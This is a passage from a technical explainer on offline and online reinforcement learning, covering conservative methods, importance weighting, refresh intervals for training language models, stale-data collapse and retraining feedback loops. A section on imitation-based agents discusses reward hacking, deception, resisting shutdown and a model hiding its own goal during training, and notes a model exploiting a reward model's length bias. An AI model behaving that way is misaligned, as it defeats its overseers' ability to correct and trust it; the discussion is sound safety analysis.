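Here d is approximately the number of features. An online learner can solve the same problems by trying about d policies, one after another. With 12 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the expression in Zanette's theorem requires more than 600,000 recorded states and actions, while an online learner can succeed with 12 policies.

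The proof uses a problem in which one safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Every other action is a point in a d-dimensional space and gives no reward, except perhaps in a tiny region around a hidden direction. In one version of the problem, choosing the action at the center of that region gives a total reward of 1, while in the other version the region contains no reward. The probability that the episode continues after an action depends on how closely the action matches the hidden direction, so a learner can locate the region from even a small log. But it can't tell whether the region contains a reward unless a logged action falls inside, and the region could be in exponentially many places, too many for any log of reasonable size to cover. The offline learner therefore has to choose between the safe action and the region without knowing which is better, and either choice loses at least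 1/2 in one of the two versions. The online learner uses d policies to locate the region and one more to check whether it contains a reward.

Zanette attributes the difficulty to bootstrapping, while Ostrovski and colleagues found that bootstrapping worsened the difficulty but did not cause it. These conclusions are compatible because Zanette studied problems constructed to be as hard as possible, while Ostrovski and colleagues studied ordinary networks playing Atari games. Zanette's problems become easy if the horizon is finite and the other assumptions stay the same.

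A fixed log can be insufficient even when the horizon is finite. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers small problems in which the learner can store every value in a table but sees only sampled outcomes. With A actions, S states and episodes of H steps, the learner may need a number of episodes proportional to A raised to the smaller of S − 1 and H, even with the best logging policy chosen in advance. With four actions and an exponent of ten, that factor is about a million.

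These are worst cases, and most logs don't come from problems designed to make offline learning fail. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats such results as a reason to make stronger assumptions about how well the chosen features can represent values, including the targets that bootstrapping produces. But Zanette's comparison does identify the online learner's advantage, which is that it can use early results to decide which data to collect next. A learner whose data must be independent of its parameters can't do this.

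## How much of the loss do conservative methods recover?

Conservative methods recover much of the performance that ordinary algorithms lose on fixed data, but they rarely outperform the best behavior the log covers. They keep the policy from acting on many of the learner's false estimates rather than correcting them.

### Reweighting the log

The oldest approach, importance weighting, makes no estimates for unlogged actions. It counts each logged episode more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new policy π would have been to make the same choices as the behavior policy β. The weight of an episode with T steps is a product of T ratios:

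w = [π(a(1) | s(1)) / β(a(1) | s(1))] × … × [π(a(T) | s(T)) / β(a(T) | s(T))]

The weighted mean of the logged returns is correct on average, provided that the behavior policy sometimes takes each action the new policy would take. The weights are the same kind of ratio that corrected for the hidden cause in the prisoner's dilemma. Each record there had only one action, but over many steps the weights become extreme.

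Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, while the new policy always takes the same action in a given state. On average, one logged episode in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) matches the new policy at all 20 steps. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all the others get 0. Even a log of a million episodes has a 39% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero however good the new policy is.

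Analysts can save some data by weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices can't have affected it. Using a reward at step 5 then requires five matching choices, which occur in one episode out of 32, but using a reward at step 20 still requires all 20 choices to match.

Language models have the same problem because every token is a separate choice. If a new model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is about 21,000. Developers usually clip or drop extreme weights, which makes the estimates steadier but biased (Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*).

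### Keeping to familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy in the same paper where they named extrapolation error. BCQ first trains a generator to produce actions like those in the log for a given state. To choose an action, it draws several candidates from the generator, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It computes its training targets the same way, so it no longer maximizes over actions unlike any in the log.

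In the earlier example, the log contained only one of the two actions at state B, and the network wrongly valued the other at 3. A good generator would propose only the logged action. The maximum at B would then be 1, and the target at A would be the correct 0.9.

BCQ is plain imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with many candidates and large adjustments. BCQ works best when good actions are common in the log. If the best action makes up 1% of the records for a state, ten candidates will include it less than 10% of the time.

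Other methods use a penalty instead of a generator. For example, they may reduce the training target by the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action. This is simple, but it also keeps the policy close to the bad actions in the log.

### Lowering doubtful estimates

Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the Overcooked agent that passed plates, changes the value estimates instead of limiting the choice of actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give several versions of it. A common one minimizes this loss, averaged over the log:

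α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action)] + ½ × [Q(s, logged action) − target]²

The sum runs over all actions available in state s. Its logarithm is close to the highest estimate in that state, so minimizing it lowers the estimates of whichever actions look best, logged or not. The next term pushes the logged action's estimate back up. The squared term is the ordinary Q-learning error, and α sets the weight of the penalty relative to it.

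At state B, where the estimates are 1 for the logged action and 3 for the other, the first term puts 88% of its downward pressure on the false estimate. The data contain no record of that other action, so the squared error doesn't counteract this pressure, and the estimate keeps falling. Once it drops below the logged action's estimate, the maximum at B selects the logged action.

Without the term that raises logged actions, a large enough α puts every estimate below the true value. Adding the term gives up that guarantee for individual actions, but the policy's average estimated value in each state still can't exceed its true value. For a policy that always takes an action with logged probability β, the penalty per step is:

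α × (1/β − 1)

This penalty is zero if the behavior policy always took that action, α if it did so half of the time, and 9α if it did so one time in ten. Chance errors in the log can push estimates up, so α must be large enough to outweigh them. A larger log allows a smaller α. The theorem requires the log to contain every action the policy might take. If an action never appears, the penalty still lowers its estimate, but the proof does not apply.

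If α is too large, the policy avoids good but uncommon actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this excess pessimism by using the logged rewards from several steps in each target. This keeps the value estimates closer to the behavior policy's true values, and Kim and Oh prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behavior policy.

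### Learning from logged actions alone

Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unlogged action during training. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a separate estimate, V, of what a good logged action is worth in the next state:

r + γ V(s′)

The algorithm fits V to the Q-values of logged actions using a squared error weighted by τ when V is too low and by 1 − τ when V is too high. Suppose two logged actions are equally common in a state, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. V is their average, 0.5, when τ is 0.5, and rises to 0.9 when τ is 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the better action.

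The policy then imitates the log, giving more weight to actions whose Q-value is above V. Because values pass backward from state to state, the method can combine good parts of different episodes, as the Overcooked agent did. Unlike the return-conditioned models that Paster and colleagues tested, it also avoids favoring an action just because of a lucky outcome. Q averages the lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same action before the lopsided error favors the better actions.

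The logs must show good actions in the states that matter, and often enough for the method to estimate their values reliably. If every logged action in a state is bad, the method learns the least bad one.

### Penalizing an uncertain model

Developers can also train a world model on the log and let the policy practice in it, but the policy may then exploit the model's mistakes, as with DreamerV3. A method called MOPO trains several models and replaces the predicted reward with:

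r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u measures the models' uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the predicted reward is 1, the uncertainty is 0.4 and λ is 2, the policy receives a reward of 0.2. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated episode with a large penalty whenever the policy enters a situation that the models predict too poorly.

These methods can use states that no logged episode visited, as long as the models predict them well. But models trained on the same log can all make the same mistake, and an uncertainty penalty based on their disagreement is then zero.

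### What pessimism guarantees

A short argument explains what the pessimistic methods have in common. Let J(π) be a policy's true value and L(π) an estimate that is never above it. If the learner picks the policy π* with the highest L, then for any other policy π:

J(π*) ≥ L(π*) ≥ L(π) = J(π) − [J(π) − L(π)]

The chosen policy can therefore fall short of π by at most the amount by which the method underestimates π, which is small when the log covers π well. Suppose one policy is worth 10 and is estimated at 9 because the log covers it well, while another is worth 15 but is estimated at only 4. The learner chooses the first and is guaranteed at least 9. An ordinary maximizer has no such guarantee, because it can choose a poor policy if it overestimates that policy's value enough.

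The log therefore has to cover only one good policy, not every policy the learner might consider. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) state the usual condition as a limit on how often the best policy would visit each state-action pair, divided by how often that pair appears in the log. This ratio is infinite if the best policy would visit even one pair that the log lacks.

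The best policy covered by the log can be much better than the log's average behavior. If a language model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the best of eight answers is correct 83% of the time. Zhang and Zhang prove that a model trained on such a log can approach this best-of-several accuracy with a single answer, if it fits the data well and the log covers the answers it learns to give.

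Pessimistic methods cannot find a better action if it is missing from the data. In Zanette's problem, a pessimistic learner takes the safe action worth 1/2, so it misses the reward of 1 when that reward is available. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), a paper on offline training for mathematical reasoning, likewise states that the quality of the best examples in the data generally limits performance.

Pessimism about rare actions also does not correct for hidden causes. With the Pong log, more records of the same kind would only have made the overestimate of center shots look more certain. The penalty's strength, α, is also hard to set. The theorems require it to be large enough, but the right value depends on the task, and developers who choose it by live trials let the learner's behavior influence training again.

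### Results on harder benchmarks

Most of the older results come from D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots and similar tasks. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that conservative Q-learning often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) reports that algorithms had saturated D4RL's standard tasks by 2024, and researchers have since moved to a harder collection, OGBench. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), its tasks test long-term planning, learning from poor data and combining parts of separate episodes.

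Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, compared eight methods on 50 OGBench tasks. Each began with a clone of the logged behavior and then improved it using the same log. The clone was a *flow policy*, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several different ways of doing a task. The table gives success rates for three of the methods, including two groups of tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes:

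| Method | All 50 tasks | Two cubes | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | 28% | 44% | 9% |
| TRQAM | 68% | 81% | 19% |
| SQAM | 75% | 58% | 54% |

TRQAM, the strongest earlier method, limits how far training can move the policy from the clone. SQAM, the new method, uses the same limit and adds a simpler variant of the conservative penalty, which lowers the value of the policy's own action relative to the logged one. SQAM did far better than TRQAM with four cubes but worse with two, so its lead over the whole collection does not hold on every task.

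On the tasks with three and four cubes, Dong and colleagues separately tried two replacements for this penalty, and neither helped much. The first was value estimates in the style of implicit Q-learning, and the second was a penalty on the distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones. They attribute this to the way SQAM improves the policy, which is by following the slope of the value estimate at the policy's own action, so an error there does the most damage. The comparison is therefore evidence about SQAM, not a general ranking of safeguards.

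Implicit Q-learning also performs worse than a newer method called Value Flows. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) compiles results for four tasks with two cubes. Implicit Q-learning succeeded 27%, 1%, 0% and 0% of the time, while Value Flows succeeded 97%, 76%, 73% and 30% of the time. Caution about unlogged actions therefore isn't enough for good performance, although the gap may also reflect differences in how the two methods represent policies and returns.

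These success rates show that offline learning has improved a great deal. But we can't tell from them what fraction of the loss it has recovered, because the comparisons include no online agent with the same design and amount of data.

### Agents built on language models

A recent comparison on real phones does include an online agent. In *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, Ye, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to operate apps by imitating verified examples, and it then completed 74.9% of test tasks. Further reinforcement learning on live devices raised this to 82.0%, while the same algorithm applied to trajectories collected in advance left it at 73.9%.

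Ye and colleagues argue that once the model's choices differ from those in the stored examples, training can only reweight the actions those examples contain. Live practice let the model find solutions that the examples lacked, including ways to recover from errors.

The report gives no error bars, so the one-point drop may be chance. The offline run recovered none of the benefit of online training, but it used an algorithm designed for online training. A method designed for offline data might have done better.

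In mathematics, where a program checks the model's answers, the choice of algorithm has affected accuracy when training on fixed data. Zhang and Zhang trained a model on a fixed pool of answers with a method that compares several answers to the same question and uses no importance weights. From 160 updates onward, their method was more accurate than its competitors at every evaluation. All of these methods learned from the same pool, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit of online training any of them recovered.

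A mixed design did as well as online training on programming problems that take several attempts. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a reference model work through the problems, then cut its attempts into partial histories. The model in training continued each history by writing one program and was rewarded according to the result. This improved two models by up to 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points and matched two methods that trained on complete live attempts.

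This works because a bad program on one attempt doesn't prevent a good one on the next. The design also limits the learner's influence on its own data. The learner's programs affect its rewards, so the data aren't independent of its parameters, but every exercise starts from a history produced by the reference model, never from anything the learner wrote.

### Good behavior from the wrong reward

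Staying close to a log can make a policy safer as well as more reliable. Li and colleagues showed this by training offline agents on the recorded states and actions with every reward set to zero, replaced with a random number, or reversed in sign. On several logs for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a pessimistic algorithm still learned to hop well. Its policies often outperformed both the behavior policy and a clone of it, and a few outperformed a policy trained on the true reward.

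Li and colleagues attribute this to a *survival instinct*, their term for a pessimistic learner's tendency to stay within the log for the long term. Suppose the reversed reward is −1 for every step the robot stays up, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying up forever is then worth −10. An online learner could find that falling ends the episode and the negative rewards, so it would learn to fall at once. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues removed the records in which an episode ended in a fall. A pessimistic learner might then assign a fall a value of −20 because it led outside the log, which would make staying up the better choice even with the reward reversed.

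Behavior cloning doesn't provide the same protection. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and the log stopped whenever an episode touched the lava. A clone of the logged behavior failed because an action that is common in the log can still lead to a place where the log ends. The pessimistic learner planned far enough ahead to avoid such places and reached the key under all three wrong rewards.

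The effect requires an algorithm that is pessimistic enough, a log that covers a good policy, and what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias* in the data, meaning that policies which stay within the log also tend to do well by the true reward. Hopper logs often have this bias because robots that stay up longer usually score higher. In HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, every episode has the same length, and agents trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the logged behavior in most cases. The effect was also weaker on logs from several policies, which contain many ways to survive without doing the task well. The algorithm matters too, since conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the logs of a walking robot.

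If the log contains only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely leave them. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of safety tasks by deleting every record with a safety cost and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized methods, with generally low safety costs, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle.

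This probably would not protect a news reader, because a click log has no equivalent of a fall. A sequence of articles that hardens a reader's opinions can be as long and as well covered in the log as one that informs him, so pessimism would not steer the recommender away from it. Deleting the harmful records would help only if someone could identify them. Even a log with no complete example of a harmful strategy may contain all of its steps. The Overcooked agent passed a plate in a way that never appeared in its data, even though its training penalized unlogged actions.

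The survival instinct can also preserve bad behavior. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods may reproduce social biases in a log, and that giving the records new rewards won't easily remove those biases. If the data favor the wrong behavior strongly enough, even training with the correct reward won't fix it. For example, if a news site has hardly ever shown a group of readers serious reporting, a reward for showing it to them may not overcome the penalty on an unfamiliar action.

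New rewards did change behavior in Overcooked, where players' recorded moves were relabeled with rewards for new goals. Those logs were varied enough for the learner to find a different way of playing. Variety therefore makes a policy easier to correct but also more dependent on the reward being right. The random recommendations that improve coverage and guard against hidden causes also weaken the protection that a narrow, well-behaved log provides against a wrong reward.

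### Imitating people who did well

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks makes a broader case for staying near human behavior. He considers agents such as the Decision Transformer, which are trained on recorded human attempts at a task and then asked for a high score. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a strange mass of whiskers and fur, while a generative model trained on real pictures produces a normal cat. Marks hopes that, in the same way, a generative model of human behavior would get high scores in normal ways.

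Such an agent doesn't explore during its first stage of training, so it can't cause harm by exploring then. Human examples also reflect values that the reward leaves out. If nobody in the data knocks over a vase, the agent probably won't either, even if doing so would raise its score. Marks expects the agent to be less likely to discover reward hacking, deception or ways to resist being turned off, for the same reason it is less likely to find better ways of doing its job. Its performance is limited to about that of the best people in the data.

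The experiments described so far offer some support. The Decision Transformers that Li and colleagues trained behaved mostly the same whether or not the rewards were correct, so the data determined most of what they did. In Overcooked, value-based learning found the plate strategy and earned more than imitation of the same log. But none of these tasks gave the agent a chance to deceive. Asking a model for a high return is also risky because it can make the model gamble.

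Marks calls his points suggestive sketches and isn't very confident in all of them. An imitator may do something new in new situations. It may also represent human behavior in an unexpected way, so that a small change inside the model leads to strange actions. Harmful behavior might not be very different from good behavior, in which case staying close to the data would do little to exclude it. Imitation also doesn't rule out a model that has acquired its own goal and behaves well in training only to further it.

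The way the operator asks for a high score strongly affects how likely a harmful strategy becomes. One way is to multiply the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/temperature), which Marks shows is equivalent to fine-tuning with a common penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a harmful strategy has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, its probability rises to 96%. Marks prefers to ask for a score in, say, the top 5% of those already seen, which can multiply the strategy's probability by at most 20, to 2%.

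To get past the human limit, developers can let the agent act and add its attempts to the training data. Marks expects the safety advantages to erode then, because after enough training on its own output, the model could come to treat broken vases, reward hacking and deception as normal and high-scoring. He thinks the change may be slow and tentative, because the model will at first treat a new strategy as unusual, which would give people time to notice and give negative feedback. He also suggests keeping human examples at a fixed share of the data, such as half.

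A simple calculation suggests that the warning period could be short. Suppose the model imitates perfectly, every harmful attempt scores in the top 5%, each round of training uses only the previous round's output, and nobody removes the harmful examples. The harmful share then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 40% and 100% in three rounds. Using the original human examples for half of the data in each round barely slows this, as the share still rises to 2%, 21% and 100%. Real models imitate less perfectly, and people who catch the behavior at 2% could remove it from the data.

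## How often must the data-collecting policy be refreshed to perform well?

An agent can often perform well with far fewer refreshes than ordinary reinforcement learning uses, but on some problems the minimum number grows with the length of the task. A *refresh* replaces the data-collecting policy with a newer version of the policy being trained. Offline training never refreshes the data-collecting policy, while fully online training refreshes it after every update. Each refresh lets the learner's parameters influence the data it trains on next, so a designer who wants to limit that influence needs to know how few refreshes are enough.

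### Counting policies instead of samples

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed counting how many different policies collect data during training. If an algorithm deploys I policies and each collects B samples, its *deployment count* is I and its sample count is I × B. A news site that refreshes its recommender once a week for ten weeks, and logs a million recommendations each week, has a deployment count of 10 and a sample count of 10 million. If it refreshed after every recommendation, it would have the same sample count but a deployment count of 10 million.

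The reason for counting deployments was that a new policy in medicine or robotics may do harm, so someone should check it before it acts. A team can closely examine ten policies, but not a million.

Standard algorithms deploy many data-collecting policies during training. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for simulated robots, changes its policy after every sample, which amounts to 100,000 to 1 million deployments on standard tasks. ME-TRPO, which also learns a model of its environment, uses 100 to 300 deployments. Matsushima and colleagues' method, BREMEN, needed only 5 to 10 to learn from scratch on four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d).

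After each deployment, BREMEN uses all the data collected so far to train several models that predict the robot's next state. It clones the policy that collected the latest batch, then improves the clone in simulated episodes. Each simulated step uses one of the models, picked at random, and BREMEN limits how far each update can move the policy. The improved policy then collects the next 100,000 or 200,000 samples. Starting from the clone keeps the new policy near situations the models can predict.

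Under the same limits on deployments, SAC, ME-TRPO and two offline methods often made hardly any progress. One of the offline methods, BCQ, keeps a policy close to the actions in its log, which probably helps little when the first log comes from a policy that acts at random. On these tasks, BREMEN needed fewer deployments than SAC without a deployment limit, but substantially more samples.

### Why long tasks need more refreshes

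Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the minimum number of deployments needed. They studied linear decision problems, in which the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of d known features, and the learner must find the weights. Each episode has H steps, and each deployment collects N episodes. The algorithm must fix N in advance, and N can grow only polynomially with d, H and the required accuracy. Without this limit on N's growth, a single deployment could be enough, because a policy acting at random would eventually try every sequence of actions.

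Even if the algorithm can deploy any policy it likes, the hardest of these problems require a number of deployments proportional to:

H / log(NH)

The logarithm has base d and is rounded up. A simplified example shows where the dependence on H comes from. Suppose a medical treatment has 60 stages with ten options at each, and patients drop out unless they get the one right option. A random policy has a 1 in 10ᵏ chance of getting a patient through k stages, so in a deployment of a million episodes, about one patient will get through six. After a refresh, the policy can take every patient through those six stages and explore the next six. It therefore needs about ten deployments to reach the end, whereas a single random policy would need about 10⁶⁰ episodes. This kind of exponential growth is why some problems can't be solved from any fixed log, and refreshes limit it by letting each deployment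 explore only a few new stages.

Huang and colleagues describe the limit of what the agent has learned as an "information boundary" that moves forward only a few steps per deployment. They point out that real patients may refuse to continue when one stage of treatment fails, leaving few records of later stages. The problem can also arise in a game whose rules never change, such as Atari's Breakout, where an agent doesn't see a screen with most of the bricks gone until it can play fairly well.

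The minimum number of refreshes is higher, proportional to d × H, if every deployed policy must always choose the same action in the same situation, because such a policy explores only a limited number of feature directions at a time. A frozen collector that makes some random choices can therefore work with fewer refreshes.

Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found an algorithm that nearly reaches the lower bound. It uses H deployments, and the total number of episodes grows roughly as:

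d² H⁵ / ε²

Here ε is how far the final policy's return may fall below the best possible return. With ten features, ten steps and an ε of 1, the expression comes to 10 million episodes in total, or 1 million per deployment.

The algorithm uses one deployment for each step of the task. Before the deployment for step h, it uses the data on earlier steps to design a random mixture of policies that will reduce its uncertainty about every feature direction at step h. This requires that some policy can reach all those directions. The best earlier algorithm had the same main term in its sample count but could need a new policy for every episode. Cutting the deployments to H therefore doesn't increase the main term in this setting, unlike in the robot experiments.

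Qiao and Wang show that an algorithm with few deployments can't also minimize the reward it loses while collecting data. With ten deployments of equal size, for example, the first policy handles a tenth of all episodes, and the algorithm has to choose that policy before it has any data.

BREMEN's 5 to 10 deployments are consistent with these lower bounds, because the bounds apply to the hardest problems in the class and many practical tasks may be much easier.

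### Refreshing a language model

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the refresh interval while training the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO). A copy of the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a scorer picked a better and a worse one, and training made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A program scored the math answers, and a separate reward model scored answers to general instructions. The researchers replaced the copy with the current model after every s updates, except in offline training, where they never replaced it.

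Math500 is a set of math problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here a version of GPT-4, prefers the model's answers to another model's.

| Refresh interval | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 updates | Not reported | 78.7% |
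| 1 update (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Offline training achieved 56% of the online improvement on Math500 and 46% on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the data-collecting policy every 100 updates achieved the full improvement on Math500, and refreshing it every ten achieved 97% of the improvement on AlpacaEval. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the small differences among the refreshed models on Math500 may be due to chance.

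Infrequent refreshes therefore recovered nearly all of the gain on these tasks, but a refresh every ten updates still meant about 150 refreshes over the 1,500 updates of an instruction run. Refreshing every 100 updates, which would have meant about 15 refreshes, was too unstable with the settings used for that task.

Refreshing also let the model exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers, and answers generally grew longer during the online and semi-online instruction runs. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by choosing the saved version of each model with the best length-adjusted score.

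The prompts in these experiments came from fixed collections of math problems and past ChatGPT conversations, so the model's answers didn't affect later prompts. Refreshing let the policy change which answers it trained on, but gave it no lasting effect on anything outside the training run. When a news site refreshes its recommender, by contrast, the new policy may change the readers whose clicks supply the next batch of data. We can infer little from the Llama results about how many refreshes would be safe, or even useful, in that case.

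### How stale can the data be?

Developers of language models face a similar question when they let data collectors lag behind the trainer to speed up training. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of this lag. If developers refresh the collectors only every few updates, the lag grows until the next refresh and then drops. Even if they refresh after every update, some lag remains because transferring the new model, generating answers and waiting for the trainer to use them all take time.

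Hu and colleagues distinguish this lag from *drift*, which is how far the learner's token probabilities have moved since the older policy generated the data. Many small updates may produce less drift than a few large ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested how the two interact by varying both the refresh interval and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, and added no correction for stale data. The table shows how many updates passed before training collapsed:

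| Refresh interval | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, gave identical results. Runs were stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep runs stable.

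This limits how much a longer interval can reduce feedback. Suppose a model needs 800 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, with a refresh every eight updates, for a total of 100 refreshes. If the developers double the interval and halve the learning rate, the model will need about 1,600 updates to change as much, which again takes about 100 refreshes. Without a correction for stale data, the number of refreshes may depend mostly on how much the model has to change.

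Unstable runs could also improve for a while before collapsing, and a lower learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. A run that looks stable after 100 updates may still fail after 300. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the larger model at an interval of 32 collapsed at the same points.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, saw similar failures in another model, Qwen3-1.7B. Training was stable with fresh data but collapsed after about 220 updates with a lag of 8, 150 with a lag of 16 and 130 with a lag of 32. They found that stale data made successive updates push the parameters in similar directions, so the model overshot. Their remedy shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the overlap is too large. With this remedy, training on stale data matched training on fresh data.

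Another remedy is per-token importance weighting. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, tested this in runs that refreshed the data-collecting model every 96 updates. The runs lasted only 100 updates, so the original model generated all but the last few updates' data. Without a correction, accuracy on a set of school math problems peaked at 73% to 74%, then fell to between 10% and 28%. With weights capped at 2, it ended at 76% to 79%. Training can therefore succeed with a frozen collector, at least for a short run, although the test used a small model and a task on which a program can check every answer.

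Pan first reached a different conclusion because of mistakes in the experiment. The safeguard in the uncorrected runs never took effect because it compared the learner with itself instead of with the older model. In a separate set-up, the software reused its first batch for 33 updates, and the weighted method's reward later fell to zero. After Pan fixed this, the method learned steadily. Comparisons of methods for stale data can therefore depend on details that don't appear in the usual training logs.

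The longest delay in this group of experiments is 256 updates. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained six models, with between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on answers at least that old. Ordinary GRPO lost accuracy on all six. Their own method, M2PO, ended at most half a point below GRPO on fresh data, and usually above it. These are the average scores on eight sets of math benchmarks for two of the models:

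| Method and data | Qwen3-Base-4B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fresh | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| GRPO, 256 updates old | 40.1% | 47.0% |
| M2PO, 256 updates old | 51.3% | 52.6% |

GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved too far from its value under the older model. This happens much more often with stale data, and it tends to affect words at turning points in the reasoning, such as "thus" and "verify". When Zheng and colleagues removed the limit, the models did well at first and then collapsed. M2PO discards only the tokens whose probabilities have changed most, until the average squared change in log probability among the rest is below 0.04. The reported scores may be slightly too high for every method, because they come from the saved version of each model that did best on the same benchmarks.

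Although this delay is long, the collector still changes during training. The trainer keeps receiving new answers, each written by the model as it was 256 updates earlier. Over a run of 4,000 updates, the policy could affect its later training data, and be changed by that data in turn, about 15 times in succession.

Other studies disagree about how completely a correction can remove the harm caused by delay. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also finds that stale answers remain useful, and it traces the harm to a narrow class of updates, which lower the probability of tokens from bad answers that the current model has already become unlikely to write. But in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16, even with the paper's proposed correction.

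The evidence is more reassuring for short delays. *DORA* (2026) examined a system that allowed a lag of at most three versions. Answers from an older version were typically 47% longer, because long answers are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. On problems of equal difficulty, the older answers were as good as the fresh ones. This doesn't show that a model learns equally well from them, and Li and colleagues found that larger lags slowed early learning. Some developers exclude old data. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, records which version of the model wrote each token and doesn't train on tokens that are too old.

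### From offline to online training

A policy trained offline can get worse when it starts learning from data it collects itself, which is a problem for a designer who hopes to need only a short period online. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) first used conservative Q-learning to train a simulated running robot on a log from a moderately skilled policy. The robot earned an average return of about 4,500. When they continued training only on the robot's own new experience, its return fell below 3,000.

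The new policy had reached situations that the log didn't cover, and bootstrapping spread the extrapolation errors from those situations until they damaged a policy that had been working well. Online experience eventually corrects such errors, but the policy can get much worse first. Drawing old and new records at random from one store prevented the early drop, but the robot learned slowly because the old records greatly outnumbered the new ones.

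Pessimism helped during the change as well as before it. Lee and colleagues started two agents from the same offline policy, but trained one agent's value estimates with a penalty for unfamiliar actions and the other's without. When the log came from fairly skilled policies, the agent without the penalty lost its good behavior and at one point earned an average return of zero. When the log contained random actions, which covered many more possibilities, the two agents did about equally well.

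Lee and colleagues' remedy is to average the estimates of several conservatively trained agents and train on a mixture of old and new data, favoring the old records that most resemble what the agent is now encountering. The agent becomes less pessimistic as it gathers experience, which lets it discover better actions than those in the log. It probably also loses the protection against a wrong reward that pessimism gave the hopping robot.

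## Does repeated retraining cause drift that no learner plans?

Repeated retraining can shift people's behavior further with every round, even if every training run uses a closed log and no run rewards the shift. When a news site retrains its recommender every month on the latest log, its readers have already spent that month with the previous version. The new version therefore learns tastes that the previous one helped to create, and then strengthens them:

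θ(k) → readers' tastes → D(k+1) → θ(k+1)

Offline training prevents an agent's behavior from affecting its training data within a run. Retraining on data the deployed agent has influenced restores that feedback between runs. If retraining is monthly, the feedback arrives once a month instead of after every update.

### A worked example

Let a single number, θ, describe the recommender: how many transfer rumors it shows each reader per day. Readers who see none want one a day on average. If the site shows them θ a day, the average they want becomes:

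1 + e × θ

Here e measures how strongly readers respond. The site starts with θ = 0 and, each round, sets θ to the average in the latest log, which is the best fit to those data.

| Round | θ when e = 0.5 | θ when e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

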